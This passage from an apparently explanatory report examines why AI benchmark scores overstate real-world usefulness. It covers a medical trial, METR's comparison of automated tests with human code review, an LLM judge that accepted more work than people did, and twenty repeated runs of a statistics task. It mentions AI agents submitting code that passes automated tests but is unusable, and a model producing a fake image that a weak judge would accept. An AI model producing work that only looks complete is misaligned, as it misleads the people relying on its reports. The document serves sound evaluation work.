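| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

The people with a model did no better than the control group on either question. A hospital that had tested only the models would have expected people using them to name a relevant condition almost every time.

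The conversations suggest two causes. Participants often left out details that the model needed, and even when the model mentioned a relevant condition, they didn't always include it in their answer. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models simulating patients, but this didn't predict the failures either. Language models may be better than a worried person at giving a tidy list of symptoms.

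The three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Acting out a scenario instead of being ill could also have made the participants more careless, or less likely to leave out a symptom that would have frightened them if it were real. But the trial shows how large the gap can be, and a better score on medical questions would not by itself close it. Penda's assistant in Nairobi avoided part of the problem because it read the patient's record directly and its users were trained clinicians.

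The insurer can check for this gap by testing the assistant with real requests from claims handlers, including the short and muddled ones. If it tests only complete requests written by the project team, it will measure something closer to the first row of the table.

### Passing the tests and passing review

Many benchmarks use software to grade answers, so their scores reflect only what the software can check. In August 2025, METR compared this kind of grading with human review of the same work. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average and had written automatic tests for each one, which the agent couldn't see.

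The agent's code passed all the tests in 38% of runs, give or take 19 points. Reviewers at METR then read 15 submissions, four of which had passed every test, and judged that none was good enough to add to the project without substantial extra work.

| Problem | In 11 submissions that failed the tests | In 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function wrong or missing | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
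| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting and similar faults | 73% | 75% |
| Other weaknesses in the code | 64% | 50% |

The automatic tests were informative about the first problem but nearly useless for the others, because nobody had designed them to check things like documentation. Anyone who read the 38% as the share of finished work would have been badly wrong.

None of the four submissions that passed contained usable code, but a sample that small is compatible with about half of such submissions being usable. The two projects also have stricter standards than most companies. The four submissions still had value, since the reviewers estimated that each would take 26 minutes to fix, about a third of the time a person had needed to do the average task from scratch.

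The old finding that no submission was usable shouldn't guide a decision about current models, which are much more capable. In 2025, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports a figure of up to 27 hours for the best public models, on harder tasks with checkable answers. These models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization, and they are also getting better at work that is hard to score.

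The difference between checkable and uncheckable work seems to have persisted. In Epoch's October test, models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment. An organization whose work is mostly judgment should probably discount scores from automatically graded tests more than a software company would.

An LLM judge used in place of fixed tests can also accept more work than people do. The Center for AI Safety built a judge for the Remote Labor Index that opens the files and inspects them as a client would. The team set the pass mark so that the judge accepted about the same share of work from four earlier systems as people had (3.3%). The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.25% and 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did.

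GPT-5.5's bathroom picture helps explain the inflated scores. The picture is a fake, but a judge has to open the 3D file to discover that, and one that is bad at using the design software won't. As models get better at producing work that looks right, a judge calibrated on earlier, clumsier models may start to give scores that are too high.

### The same request twenty times

A benchmark that asks each question once can't show whether a model would fail again on the same request. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* tested for repeated failures, and measured the size of the errors, using a statistics competition from 2016. Entrants had to write one program to estimate a treatment's effect in 7,700 simulated datasets they weren't allowed to see. In 2026 the researchers gave the original instructions to OpenAI's ChatGPT Codex 5.2 twenty times and ran all 20 programs it wrote.

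| Result | Programs |
|---|---|
| Did not run | 3 |
| Ran, with extreme errors | 5 |
| Ran, with smaller errors but below the middle of the original field | 4 |
| Ran about as well as the middle of the original field | 8 |

Scoring the model only on whether its programs ran would have given it 85%. But two of the 17 programs that ran had errors of more than 100 billion standard deviations, in a field where an effect of 0.8 is considered large. Those two raise the average error of the 17 above 19 billion standard deviations, which is not representative of any of them. The distribution of errors in the table is much more useful than either the average or the 85% score.

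The most dangerous program may be the one with the smallest of the five extreme errors, about 3.1 standard deviations, because a busy analyst might accept a very large treatment effect, while nobody would believe one that was off by billions. The causes were also hard to spot. Some programs ignored part of the instructions about the data, and others gave extra weight to the wrong observations.

Experts did better on average and varied less, and none of the 20 programs matched the best entries from 2016. The comparison somewhat favors the experts, because the statisticians presumably chose and checked the entries they submitted, while the researchers counted everything the model wrote. It also covers only one task and one model, which newer models have since overtaken. Newer models may make fewer errors of this kind, but a score based on one attempt per question wouldn't show that.

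The insurer can easily repeat the experiment, for example by having the assistant draft letters for 20 claim files ten times each and reading the 200 drafts. A random sample of live letters already includes variation between drafts, since each letter is drafted afresh, but a single run of a fixed set of test files does not. If the assistant wrongly denies cover in one out of ten drafts for the same file, a single run has a 90% chance of missing the error.
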